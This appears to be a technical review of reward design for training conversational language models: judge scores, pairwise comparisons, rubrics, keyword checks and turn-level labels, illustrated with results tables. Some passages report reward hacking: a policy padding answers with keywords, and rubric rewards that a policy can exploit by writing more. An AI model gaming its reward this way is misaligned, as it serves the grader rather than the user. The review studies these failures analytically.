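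In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues test the same idea, called a soft-Likert reward, within GRPO. The method reads the probabilities at a single token, which rules out a 10-point scale because "10" needs two digits. Models trained with 5-point and 7-point scales scored 0.263 and 0.254, respectively, on the 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Neither beat the untrained model's 0.266, so the comparison is weak evidence about which scale is better for a reward that works.

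The main experiment used two judges and gave more weight to whichever was more certain of its rating. On the full set of English prompts, this method scored 0.330, slightly below the 0.339 from the best single judge. The score rose to 0.364 when the experiment also cancelled the update for any reply on which the judges differed by more than 1.2 points. With the same rule but whole-number ratings, the score was 0.295. The averaging therefore seems to help only when the most disputed replies are excluded from the updates. The result may be fragile, because lowering the limit from 1.2 points to 1.0 cut the score on a validation set from 0.365 to 0.235.

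When a judge's probabilities aren't available, a trainer can ask it for several scores and average them. When Landesberg averaged five scores per reply, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. The accuracy of the picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie often picked the wrong reply. Scoring again only when the top two replies were close gave 87% of this gain with 23% of the extra calls.

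### Human disagreement

Judge models are usually checked against human ratings, but people also struggle with fine distinctions. In *BEAGLE* (2026), two doctoral students rated the realism of simulated students' programming work. They couldn't reliably separate neighbouring levels in the middle of a 5-point scale, so *BEAGLE* switched to three levels and got substantial agreement. *GANDR* (2026) describes a similar problem at the top of a 5-point scale for legal answers. Whenever the judge model gave a 4, both human raters gave a 5, and merging the two levels raised exact agreement to 86%.

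People also use the same scale differently. When three experts scored AI outputs for *FUSE* (2026), one was consistently stricter than the others and scored in steps of five points on a 100-point scale. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes a rater's strictness if that rater scores every reply in the group, but if different raters score different replies, the strictness looks like a difference in quality.

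*FUSE* treats the agreement between experts as an upper limit on how well a judge can match them, but that limit depends on whom the judge is compared with. Suppose each person, deciding independently, picks the more popular of two replies 75% of the time. Two people then agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge that always picks the more popular reply agrees with one person 75% of the time and with the majority of five people about 90% of the time. So a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other by predicting the popular choice. For replies meant to give emotional support, however, the judge in *MindTailor* (2026) matched human preferences 69% of the time, or 77% without ties, slightly less often than people agree with each other.

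The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a judge whose agreement with human labels exceeded the level of agreement between people. For each pair of replies, Reflection had five people choose the better one and rate both on nine qualities, such as coverage, focus and tone. It averaged the judgments of the three people who agreed most to produce the final label, then ran an automated search for the version of the judge's instructions that best matched the labels. Leaving out the other two people's judgments probably made it easier for the judge to exceed human agreement, because it made the labels more consistent than human opinion is.

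Reflection collected new labels every two weeks on replies from the latest version of the model, because people's priorities changed as the model improved. Coverage mattered most when replies were weak, and focus mattered more later. In a final check, the judge predicted that Beam's replies would beat those of GLM-5.2, a rival model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time. The close match shows that the judge was accurate on average. It is weaker evidence about single replies, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate but still affect each training update.

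### The costs of comparison

Comparing every pair in a group of G replies takes G(G − 1)/2 judge calls, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. Judging each pair in both orders, to correct for judges that favour whichever reply comes first, doubles the number of calls. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took 11.5 hours with pointwise scores, 67.8 with three tournaments and 88.6 with all pairs. Ranking the whole group in one call takes much less compute, and in Yu's test it was almost as accurate as comparing replies two at a time.

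Comparisons within a group also provide no absolute standard. The average result is the same whether all the replies are excellent or all are terrible, so the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues had to rely on separate tests for that. The best of four bad replies also gets the full positive advantage. GRPO can reward the best of a bad group when it uses ratings too, but then the trainer can at least see that the scores are low.

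Comparisons also discard the size of a difference. In Yu's example, one option always scores 0, while another scores 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons, although its average is −1.1. This matters for advice that is usually a little better but occasionally disastrous. But ignoring size can help when the sizes are unreliable. *GOPO* (2026) replaces a reward model's scores with their ranks within the group, and its policies earned higher average rewards than GRPO's throughout training.

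Finally, comparisons can contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but then C to A, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues found at least one such contradiction in 15.2% of sets of five replies with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and in 24.3% with GPT-4o. Most of the contradictions involved ties. When they added up the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most probable result, the rates fell to 4.4% and 6.0%. When three replies beat each other in a circle, each wins once and loses once, so all three get an advantage of zero. A Bradley-Terry model also gives them equal scores, because it places every reply on a single scale.

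Reflection avoided several of these drawbacks by comparing each reply with a fixed reference reply (the anchor). The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly favouring the anchor to strongly favouring the policy's reply, and these became rewards from 0 to 1. This takes one judge call per reply, and the anchor provides a constant standard throughout training. The two replies also appeared in the same order for the whole group, so any preference for the first position cancelled out. Reflection chose this method after pointwise scores within each group had covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Using the judge's probability of preferring a reply as the reward also failed, because a judge can be nearly certain that one reply is better even when it is only slightly better. Tiny differences, or none at all, earned almost the maximum reward.

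The anchor has to be about as good as the policy's replies. When it was too weak, the policy beat it so consistently that the rewards bunched at the top of the scale. Even anchors from mid-sized models had become too easy to beat by the end of training. In this part of the training, Reflection cut every conversation to the user's first message, so the reward covered only opening replies.

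## Building a score from a list of criteria

A judge that rates a reply 8 out of 10 has to weigh accuracy, tone, completeness and other qualities together, and the score doesn't show how it weighed them. A rubric splits this judgement into separate criteria. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. This sum can take many values, so two acceptable replies can receive different rewards.

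### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for a reply ŷ to a prompt x as

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

In this formula, k is the number of criteria and w is the weight of each one. The check c equals 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion of weight 1, such as "the answer matches the reference", the formula reduces to that one check, which is the binary reward used in mathematics. Checks can also have more than two levels. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and scales that describe each of several levels as a middle ground between checklists and written critiques.

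Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories and give them weights of 1.0 (Essential), 0.7 (Important), 0.3 (Optional) and 0.9 (Pitfall). A Pitfall is a likely mistake, and a reply earns its weight by avoiding the mistake. Suppose the rubric for the user who will miss a friend's wedding has one criterion of each kind:

- Essential: tells the user to let the friend know soon.
- Important: suggests some wording.
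- Optional: proposes a way to celebrate together later.
- Pitfall: avoids recommending a made-up excuse.

A reply that meets all but the Important criterion earns 2.2 of the 2.9 available, or about 0.76. The table compares it with three other replies in a GRPO group.

| Reply | Essential | Important | Optional | Pitfall | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.66 |
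| Suggests no wording | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | −0.13 |
| Recommends a made-up excuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Suggests waiting until the week of the wedding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | −0.90 |

All four replies meet the Optional criterion, so it adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. A criterion of any weight affects the update only if some replies in the group meet it and others don't. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards, but it does make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics.

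### From reference answers to a trained model

A rubric like this one fits a single prompt, so training needs thousands of them. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them:

1. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with a reference answer.
2. A model read each question and its reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria.
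3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question.
4. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against the rubric.
5. GRPO turned the 16 rewards into an update.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric lists the formula and the smaller first dose as Essential criteria, and the reason for the smaller dose as an Important one. A judge can check for these points without knowing how to treat the patient, because the rubric contains the medical knowledge.

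Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and the formula adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category names, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version gave the best results overall, and both versions did better than a fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) applied to every question. A single rating can account for cases that fixed weights handle badly, such as one error that spoils an otherwise good answer. But a developer can't trace a low rating to a particular criterion, and whole-number ratings can still tie, as they do without a rubric.

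The scoring method can change the reward even when the criteria stay the same. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same writing and role-play replies and got different score distributions. Continuous scores bunched together as training went on, while checklists may give too little signal and deductions for flaws may be too harsh. They suggest combining methods, for example by using a checklist for requirements and a continuous score to distinguish between the replies that pass.

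### How much comes from the reference answer

A rubric written from a reference answer contains much of that answer's content, so a model trained with the rubric may improve because of that content rather than the list format. Gunjal and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, training on about 3,500 prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

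| Reward during training | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, then one rating | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric raised the score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference raised it by 8.1 points. Using both raised it by 12.0 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, probably because they gave the judge some of the same information. Much of the best result may therefore come from the reference answers. A trainer who already has them gains about 4 points by turning them into rubrics.

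The left-hand column matters more for a trainer without reference answers, and the rubric made a large difference there. The rubrics don't have to come from a strong model. The policy reached 31.9% when Qwen-7B wrote them without references, compared with 34.2% when GPT-4o did. A list of what to look for seems to help a judge even when it contains little expert knowledge.

HealthBench favours rubrics because it grades answers against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini also judged answers in both training and the main evaluation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that avoids both problems, the best rubric method beat plain ratings by about 7% in relative terms. The benefit also varied with the judge. In a separate comparison, rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter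 one.

Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly less than the 35.9% from model-written rubrics with references. Human authorship matters more in some other tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a benchmark of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers on which human-written rubrics made judges 27% more accurate than model-written ones. It also cites a test in which rubrics from a simple prompt reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 55.6% to 42.9%, so a bad rubric can be worse than none. The reference answers may explain why the model-written rubrics for HealthBench did so well.

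### Checking key points by program

A reference answer can also supply criteria that a program can check, so training needs no judge. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, prepare the checks before training and score each answer in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to the question must cover.
2. For each key point, it picks out keywords or short phrases from the reference answer. Together these make up about 15% of the reference.
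3. It writes three to six small Python functions that check style, such as length, paragraph count and use of lists, and gives each a weight.
4. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference.
5. The reward is the average of this content score and the weighted style score.

The content score is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The program divides the length of this series by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. Suppose the reference answer about a lost parcel has the keywords "courier", "address", "refund" and "Friday", in that order. A reply with "refund", "courier" and "Friday", in that order, matches at most two in the right order, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. A reply that uses each keyword twice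 before moving to the next matches all four but contains eight, so it also scores 0.5. Jiang and colleagues used three reference answers per question and took the best match for each key point.

The order and the penalty for repetition were essential. When Jiang and colleagues scored answers only by the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. That policy averaged 17.8 on five tests of open-ended tasks, compared with 31.1 for the full method. The next table compares the full method with the alternatives on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Every method used 10,000 prompts except imitation, which used 100,000.

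| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Preparing the data cost $21.36. Each training step took 0.71% longer with the checks than with random rewards, and 6.05% longer with the rubric judge. The lead over imitation is small, but it required a tenth as many prompts.

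Like other measures of word overlap, keyword matching can miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. The style functions cover only what code can measure, and Jiang and colleagues rely on the keywords to capture tone indirectly. This approach works much better for a question with definite content than for a message from someone who is upset.

A trainer can also choose separately for each criterion whether a program or a judge model scores it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about images. If a criterion concerned a definite value, such as a time or a position, a model extracted the value from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. The extracting model was not given the correct value, so it couldn't copy that value by mistake. A judge model handled the other criteria.

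### What a small amount of expert time can add

Rubrics written by experts are expensive. Chen and colleagues report that HealthBench needed 262 physicians. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to make about 100 expert judgements enough for a whole training run. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite a user's question as a search query.

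For each pair of question and rewrite, an expert read the passages that the search returned and graded from 0 to 2 how well they answered the question. The expert then explained the result by grading four qualities of the rewrite:

- whether it kept the user's intent (weight 0.35)
- whether it included the right names, dates and places (0.25)
- whether it was specific (0.25)
- whether it was cleanly written (0.15)

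A judge model used these as criteria to score every rewrite during training, again from 0 to 2. The reward combined the weighted rubric score, which counted for 15%, 30% or 45% of the total, with a program's graded score for the search results.

| Reward | Groups with unequal rewards | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.91% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 67.96% |
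| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00% |

The graded search score alone cut the share of degenerate groups from 93.5% to 58.6%, yet the trained model's rewrites did no better than the original question. Adding the rubric made only a few more groups useful but produced all of the improvement. The experts' main contribution was therefore to make the reward favour better rewrites. Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1).

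The comparison with the binary reward is less fair because Bansal and colleagues resampled degenerate groups only when they trained with graded rewards. The questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, so the experiment made little use of financial expertise. Rewriting a search query is a narrow task that four criteria can cover fairly well, but conversation is much broader.

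### Who chooses the weights

Gunjal and colleagues set their four weights by hand. In the wedding example, the reply that misses the Essential criterion still scores 0.66. Meeting only the Important and Optional criteria adds as much to the score as meeting only the Essential one (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0).

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which, with equal weights, a reply that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. To set better weights, a model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, and a criterion counts as more important only if it wins both times. Suppose criterion A is more important than B and C, B and C are equal, and a win means twice the weight. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. When no weights fit all the comparisons exactly, the method calculates a compromise from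 the principal eigenvector of the comparison table. On six preference datasets, the resulting weights predicted the preferred reply better than equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly. A rubric of eight criteria needs at least 56 comparisons, but only once per prompt.

Experts don't always give the most weight to the criteria that matter most. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged only about 0.2 and was negative in 10 of the rubrics.

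Precise weights may matter little for training. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and one trained without the category labels scored 38.8%. Compared with the complete rubrics, removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference, but keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The breadth of the list therefore seems to matter more than the labels. A judge that reads the whole rubric can often infer which criteria are important without labels.

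Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the Pitfalls didn't help because a model has trouble predicting the mistakes that matter. The wording could be another reason. They told the rubric-writing model to start each Pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes the mistake itself. If a Pitfall had a positive weight, the formula would reward a reply for making that mistake unless someone reversed the wording.

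Yu and colleagues added a gate that gives a reply no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The weighted sum counts only for replies that pass. On 15 tests of image understanding, their full method beat training with exact checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, though it also changed several other things. But if every reply in a group fails an essential criterion, all the rewards are 0 and the group is degenerate again.

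### Criteria that overlap

Criteria with different wording can reward the same thing. In another example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, one reply explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative one makes a recommendation. The less informative reply scores higher because three criteria reward that recommendation. Setting weights by comparing criteria in pairs doesn't fully solve this. If the model gives a more important criterion twice the weight of each duplicate, the three duplicates together still outweigh it.

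Criteria can overlap even when their wording suggests they are distinct. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria that were meant to be distinct. The correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60, so the five criteria probably measured two or three underlying qualities. Correlation alone isn't a good reason to delete a criterion, since each of the five still added some information about which work to accept. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria and also adjusts the weights so that correlated ones don't count too much.

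A simple sum also doesn't account for how one criterion can depend on another. In the bicarbonate question, showing the calculation steps is worth little if the formula is wrong, but a reply can still earn credit for them.

### Qualities that no list captures

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to describe in advance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers scored some documents against expert-written rubrics and compared others directly. The average rank correlation with the intended quality order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

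The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where the better document won 66.9% of the time with direct comparison and 54.2% with rubric scores. Combining many judgements cancels out much of the error and makes a modest advantage look very large. GRPO also averages over many groups, but each update depends on only a few judgements, so the smaller gap may better predict what a trainer would gain.

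*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out two weaknesses in this test. The three levels came from different prompts, so every aspect of a document got better or worse together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that. The researchers also hadn't checked the rubrics against graded answers. On American law exams, a judge that used a rubric while comparing answers did as well as ordinary rubric scoring, so a trainer can combine rubrics with comparisons.

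Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, some measure of quality has no correlation with the resulting score. This rules out a single list that works for every purpose, but it doesn't show that a rubric written for a particular question will fail.

In practice, it is also easier to list what a reply should contain than everything that could go wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rubrics for 500 prompts and finds that 90.2% of the weight rewards a reply for containing something, while only 8.6% rewards it for leaving something out. A policy can exploit this by writing more. A reply to the wedding question could suggest wording, propose a later celebration and still sound cold, without losing points on any of the four criteria.

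Rubrics also become less informative as the policy improves. Once every reply in a group meets every criterion, they all receive a reward of 1, even if one is much better written than the rest. Chen and colleagues describe methods that compare the policy's latest replies with a reference model's during training and add criteria for differences the existing list missed.

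## Labelling each turn directly

A rating, comparison or rubric can apply to any reply, so a trainer can use one on every turn of a conversation. In the conversation about changing a flight, a labeller can then mark down the turn with the wrong fee and still approve the five useful turns before it. How much these labels help depends on what the labeller can see and which question the labeller answers.

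### What the labeller sees and answers

What a labeller can judge about a turn depends on how much of the conversation they see. Suppose a user can't sleep, and the assistant asks when they usually go to bed. A labeller who sees only the conversation up to that point can judge whether the question was sensible, given what the assistant knew. If they also see the user's next message, they have some evidence of whether the question worked. The user may reveal that they work night shifts, or may lose patience. This evidence is noisy, because people also lose patience for reasons unrelated to the last reply. A labeller who sees the whole conversation can trace a later failure back to the question. Working backwards from a final score to label each turn is a separate method.

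The labeller may rate the quality of the reply, judge whether it made progress, or name the type of error. These can give different results, since a kind reply may not help solve the user's problem. Quality suits a scale of four or five levels. Progress suits −1, 0 and +1, because a reply can also set the conversation back. An error type is a category, so the trainer still has to decide how many points to deduct for each type.

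### Phone systems and algebra

Developers of telephone dialogue systems used such ratings long before large language models. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward that Ultes and colleagues built from "interaction quality", a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the exchange is going. Three people rated calls to a bus information service, and a classifier learned to predict their ratings. To compute the reward, Ultes and colleagues subtracted 1 from the rating, multiplied the result by five, and subtracted the number of turns, so a rating of 4 after six turns gave 15 − 6 = 9. The same classifier then supplied rewards for systems that found restaurants, hotels and laptops. A test for the correct bus timetable could not have been reused in this way.

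Open-ended chat proved harder to score. Serban and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate possible replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (highly appropriate and interesting). A model trained on these ratings produced scores that had a correlation of only 0.40 with the workers' ratings.

In mathematics, a labeller can mark each step of a written solution as right or wrong. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, cites Lightman and colleagues (2023) among those who demonstrated the power of such labels. The same idea can be applied to conversation by judging each turn as well as the result. But if a solution expands 2(x + 3) as 2x + 3, the step is wrong whatever follows, and a labeller can see this from the line above. The question about bedtime can't be judged from the earlier turns alone, because it was a good move only if it brought out the night shifts.

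*StepTool* (2024) similarly distinguishes steps in tool use from steps in mathematics. A mathematical step is text that the model writes, labelled by whether it is correct, whereas a tool-use step is an exchange with an outside system, labelled by whether the tool call worked and how much it contributed to the task.

Labelling turns in a conversation differs only in degree from labelling steps in mathematics. Some conversational errors are like errors in algebra, since a wrong fee is wrong even if the customer accepts it, and a correct step in a proof can still lead nowhere. Labels for facts, broken rules and ignored instructions therefore carry over fairly well from mathematics. Labelling questions, reassurance and suggestions requires either predicting their effect or checking what happened next.

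### Reading the user's next message

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, tested the second option on customer-service agents. Their unit is everything the agent does between two user messages, including any tool calls. A language model plays the customer, and with each message it also records a private label for what the customer is doing. The trainer converts this label into a score for the agent's preceding turn:

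- +1 if the customer confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for
- 0 if the message is vague or malformed
- −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind

The agent never sees the labels. Zhao and colleagues found that adding these scores to the usual binary reward for completing the task raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with training on the binary reward alone. The averages cover nine sets of tasks and three training runs.

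The gains were uneven. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of telecom tasks, but the smaller model's fell from 52.2% to 43.8% on one set of retail tasks. In a single-run check, the improvement disappeared when Zhao and colleagues moved every score to a neighbouring turn or randomised its sign. This suggests that the benefit comes from matching each reaction to the right turn, not just from giving turns different scores.

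A customer's reaction is still an imperfect measure of the reply's quality. A customer who doesn't know the airline's rules may accept the wrong fee, so the agent gets +1 for a mistake. The agent can also lose a point because a customer changed their mind over something outside the conversation. Real customers also don't supply private labels, so a person or a model would have to infer the reaction from the customer's message.

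### A human scheme and its agreement

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, built one of the fullest sets of human labels for turns. The conversations mix text and images, as when a user asks for a cake design and then for changes to it. Language models wrote both sides, starting from 15,604 opening questions. Thirty full-time workers then produced 32,459 sets of annotations in three stages:

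1. A worker scores each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities, then picks the better turn from two conversations.
2. The worker scores the whole conversation on five further qualities and picks the better of the two conversations.
3. Quality controllers review the labels and send back those with low consistency for relabelling. The researchers also check 20% of the data themselves.

Written descriptions define each level. For coherence with earlier turns, a turn scores 0 if it is irrelevant or contradictory, 1 if it is partly relevant with clear inconsistencies, 2 if it is mostly coherent with minor deviations, and 3 if it is fully consistent. For some qualities, workers also wrote their reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements.

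| What workers scored | Quality | Agreement | Agreement with written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Match between text and images | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Turn | Realism of the images | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Turn | Coherence with earlier turns | 85.9% | – |
| Turn | Clarity and correctness of the text | 86.3% | – |
| Conversation | Awareness of context | 82.1% | – |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | 81.4% | – |
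| Conversation | Recognition of crucial steps | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Conversation | Match between text and images | 80.6% | – |
| Conversation | Consistency of style | 83.2% | – |

Agreement averaged 84.8% for turns and 82.2% for whole conversations, so judging one turn was slightly easier. Chen and colleagues say written feedback adds 5 to 10 points, but their own figures show gains of 1.7 to 4.6.

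These percentages look high partly because raters can agree by chance. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if raters kept their usual mix of scores but assigned them at random. If the four scores were equally common, chance agreement would be 25%, and the 85.9% agreement on coherence would correspond to a kappa of 0.81. If 80% of the scores were 3 and the rest were 2, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 85.9% would correspond to a kappa of 0.56.

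The scores probably do cluster. Chen and colleagues also had language models score the turns, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same coherence score as people 78.3% of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.12. This combination is typical when most turns deserve the same score, because a judge can then agree with people often without recognising the exceptions, which matter most for training.

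The guidelines also told workers to withdraw questions that they couldn't grade, including topics beyond their knowledge and highly subjective tasks such as creative writing. The agreement figures therefore leave out some of the hardest cases, which are among those where a trainer most needs a graded reward.

Disagreements can be settled by relabelling or by voting. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five people with training or experience in counselling compared replies to the same message. A reply needed three votes to win, and a split of two, two and one counted as a tie. Voting gives one clean label but discards the difference between a unanimous choice and a narrow one, which an average of several ratings would keep.

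### Labels without annotators

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues labelled replies automatically, without human ratings. They took 17,877 conversations between pairs of people getting to know each other, and replaced some of one speaker's replies with random replies from other conversations. A real reply scored +1 and a substituted one −1. They made several versions of each conversation: one with no replies replaced, one with the first replaced, one with the first two replaced, and so on. A conversation with eight replies gave nine versions, with total scores of 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8. This produced 149,308 labelled conversations.

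They then trained a network to predict the total. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true totals when it read at least 10 sentences of history, and most strongly with 25. It needed a long history partly because an average conversation had about 15 messages, and a network that reads one or three of them can't count the substitutions in the rest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much history a labeller needs to judge one turn.

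Substitution can teach a model to recognise replies that ignore the conversation, but the labels are noisy even for this purpose. In one example, a speaker mentions letting a young son watch horror films, and the other replies that they work in the movies as well. This reply earns +1 because a person wrote it. In the distorted version, a speaker mentions an old job in human services and gets the reply "very cool . i had one of those .", which earns −1 although it almost fits the conversation.

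The larger limitation is that every real reply gets the same score, whether dull or thoughtful, and a current language model rarely writes something that belongs in a different conversation. Like a binary judge, these labels couldn't rank the four replies about missing a friend's wedding. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues tested their predictor only on more conversations labelled this way, so its accuracy shows that it can detect substitutions but doesn't show whether it can recognise what people like. Subtler substitutions, such as a wrong fee in place of the right one, could teach more, but whoever makes them has to know the right fee.

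### Judge models with an answer key

A judge model can label turns during training, as the policy produces them. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, call their version Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning, or TARL. After each conversation between an agent and a simulated shop customer, GPT-4.1 reads the whole transcript together with the correct tool calls, and gives every turn one of three scores:

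- +1 for a turn without problems
- 0 for a minor issue that the agent later corrects, or for a consequence of an earlier major error
- −1 for a major error, such as cancelling the wrong order

At most one turn per conversation can get −1, so the judge has to pick out where the conversation went wrong. The reward adds 10 points for a successful conversation and up to 5 for positive turn scores, and subtracts 5 for a major error, marked by the −1. If the judge gave the failed flight conversation +1 for the five useful turns and the final correction, 0 for defending the wrong fee and −1 for quoting it, the six positive scores out of a possible eight would add 3.75 points and the error would subtract 5, for a total of −1.25. A conversation that went wrong at the first turn and never recovered would get −5. A binary reward would give both conversations 0.

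An 8-billion-parameter model initially completed 42.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. GRPO with a binary reward raised this to 51.3%, and TARL to 53.9%. The test has 115 tasks, so TARL's lead is three tasks. Mixing mathematics problems into the training raised TARL's score to 57.4%, but adding them without TARL had little effect.

Tan and colleagues got this modest gain without crediting individual turns. With GRPO, they added the points together and gave every turn the same advantage, so the useful turns in the flight conversation would still share the penalty for the wrong fee. When they used PPO and applied each turn's score to that turn, training became unstable and did worse than PPO without turn scores. They suspect that this method relies too heavily on the judge being right about each turn, whereas a total is less sensitive to one mistaken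 label. TARL is therefore evidence that turn labels can improve a score for the whole conversation, but also a reason to be cautious about applying each label to its own turn.

The judge also had an answer key. The same is true in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), where a judge scores each turn of a search agent between −1 and +1. A turn gains 0.3 if the search results help towards the known answer, gains 0.1 for the correct format and loses 0.2 for an incorrect one. Both tasks have known answers to check against, unlike judging whether a reply comforted someone.

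### A judge for emotional support

Zou and colleagues train a model to support people in distress. They have no answer key, so a judge model scores each reply. They prompt the judge to act as an impartial expert psychologist and score only the latest reply, using earlier turns as context. It gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, without explanations, for empathy, quality of information, naturalness and choice of strategy. Each level has a description. For strategy, 5 means a well-timed approach that moves the person towards relief, insight or action, 2 means one that doesn't fit the person's needs or comes too early, and 1 means one that makes the distress worse.

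Strategy counts twice as much as each of the other criteria. Scores of 4, 3, 4 and 2 give a reward of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2}{2.5} = 0.6$$

The highest possible reward is 1 and the lowest is 0.2.

The judge scores each reply before the simulated user answers, so it has to predict the reply's effect, which is a handicap in emotional support. As Zou and colleagues point out, an early question may get a modest score but reveal the person's main worry, which makes later replies more useful. Their training method compensates by simulating up to three further turns and crediting the earlier choice with those turns' average score.

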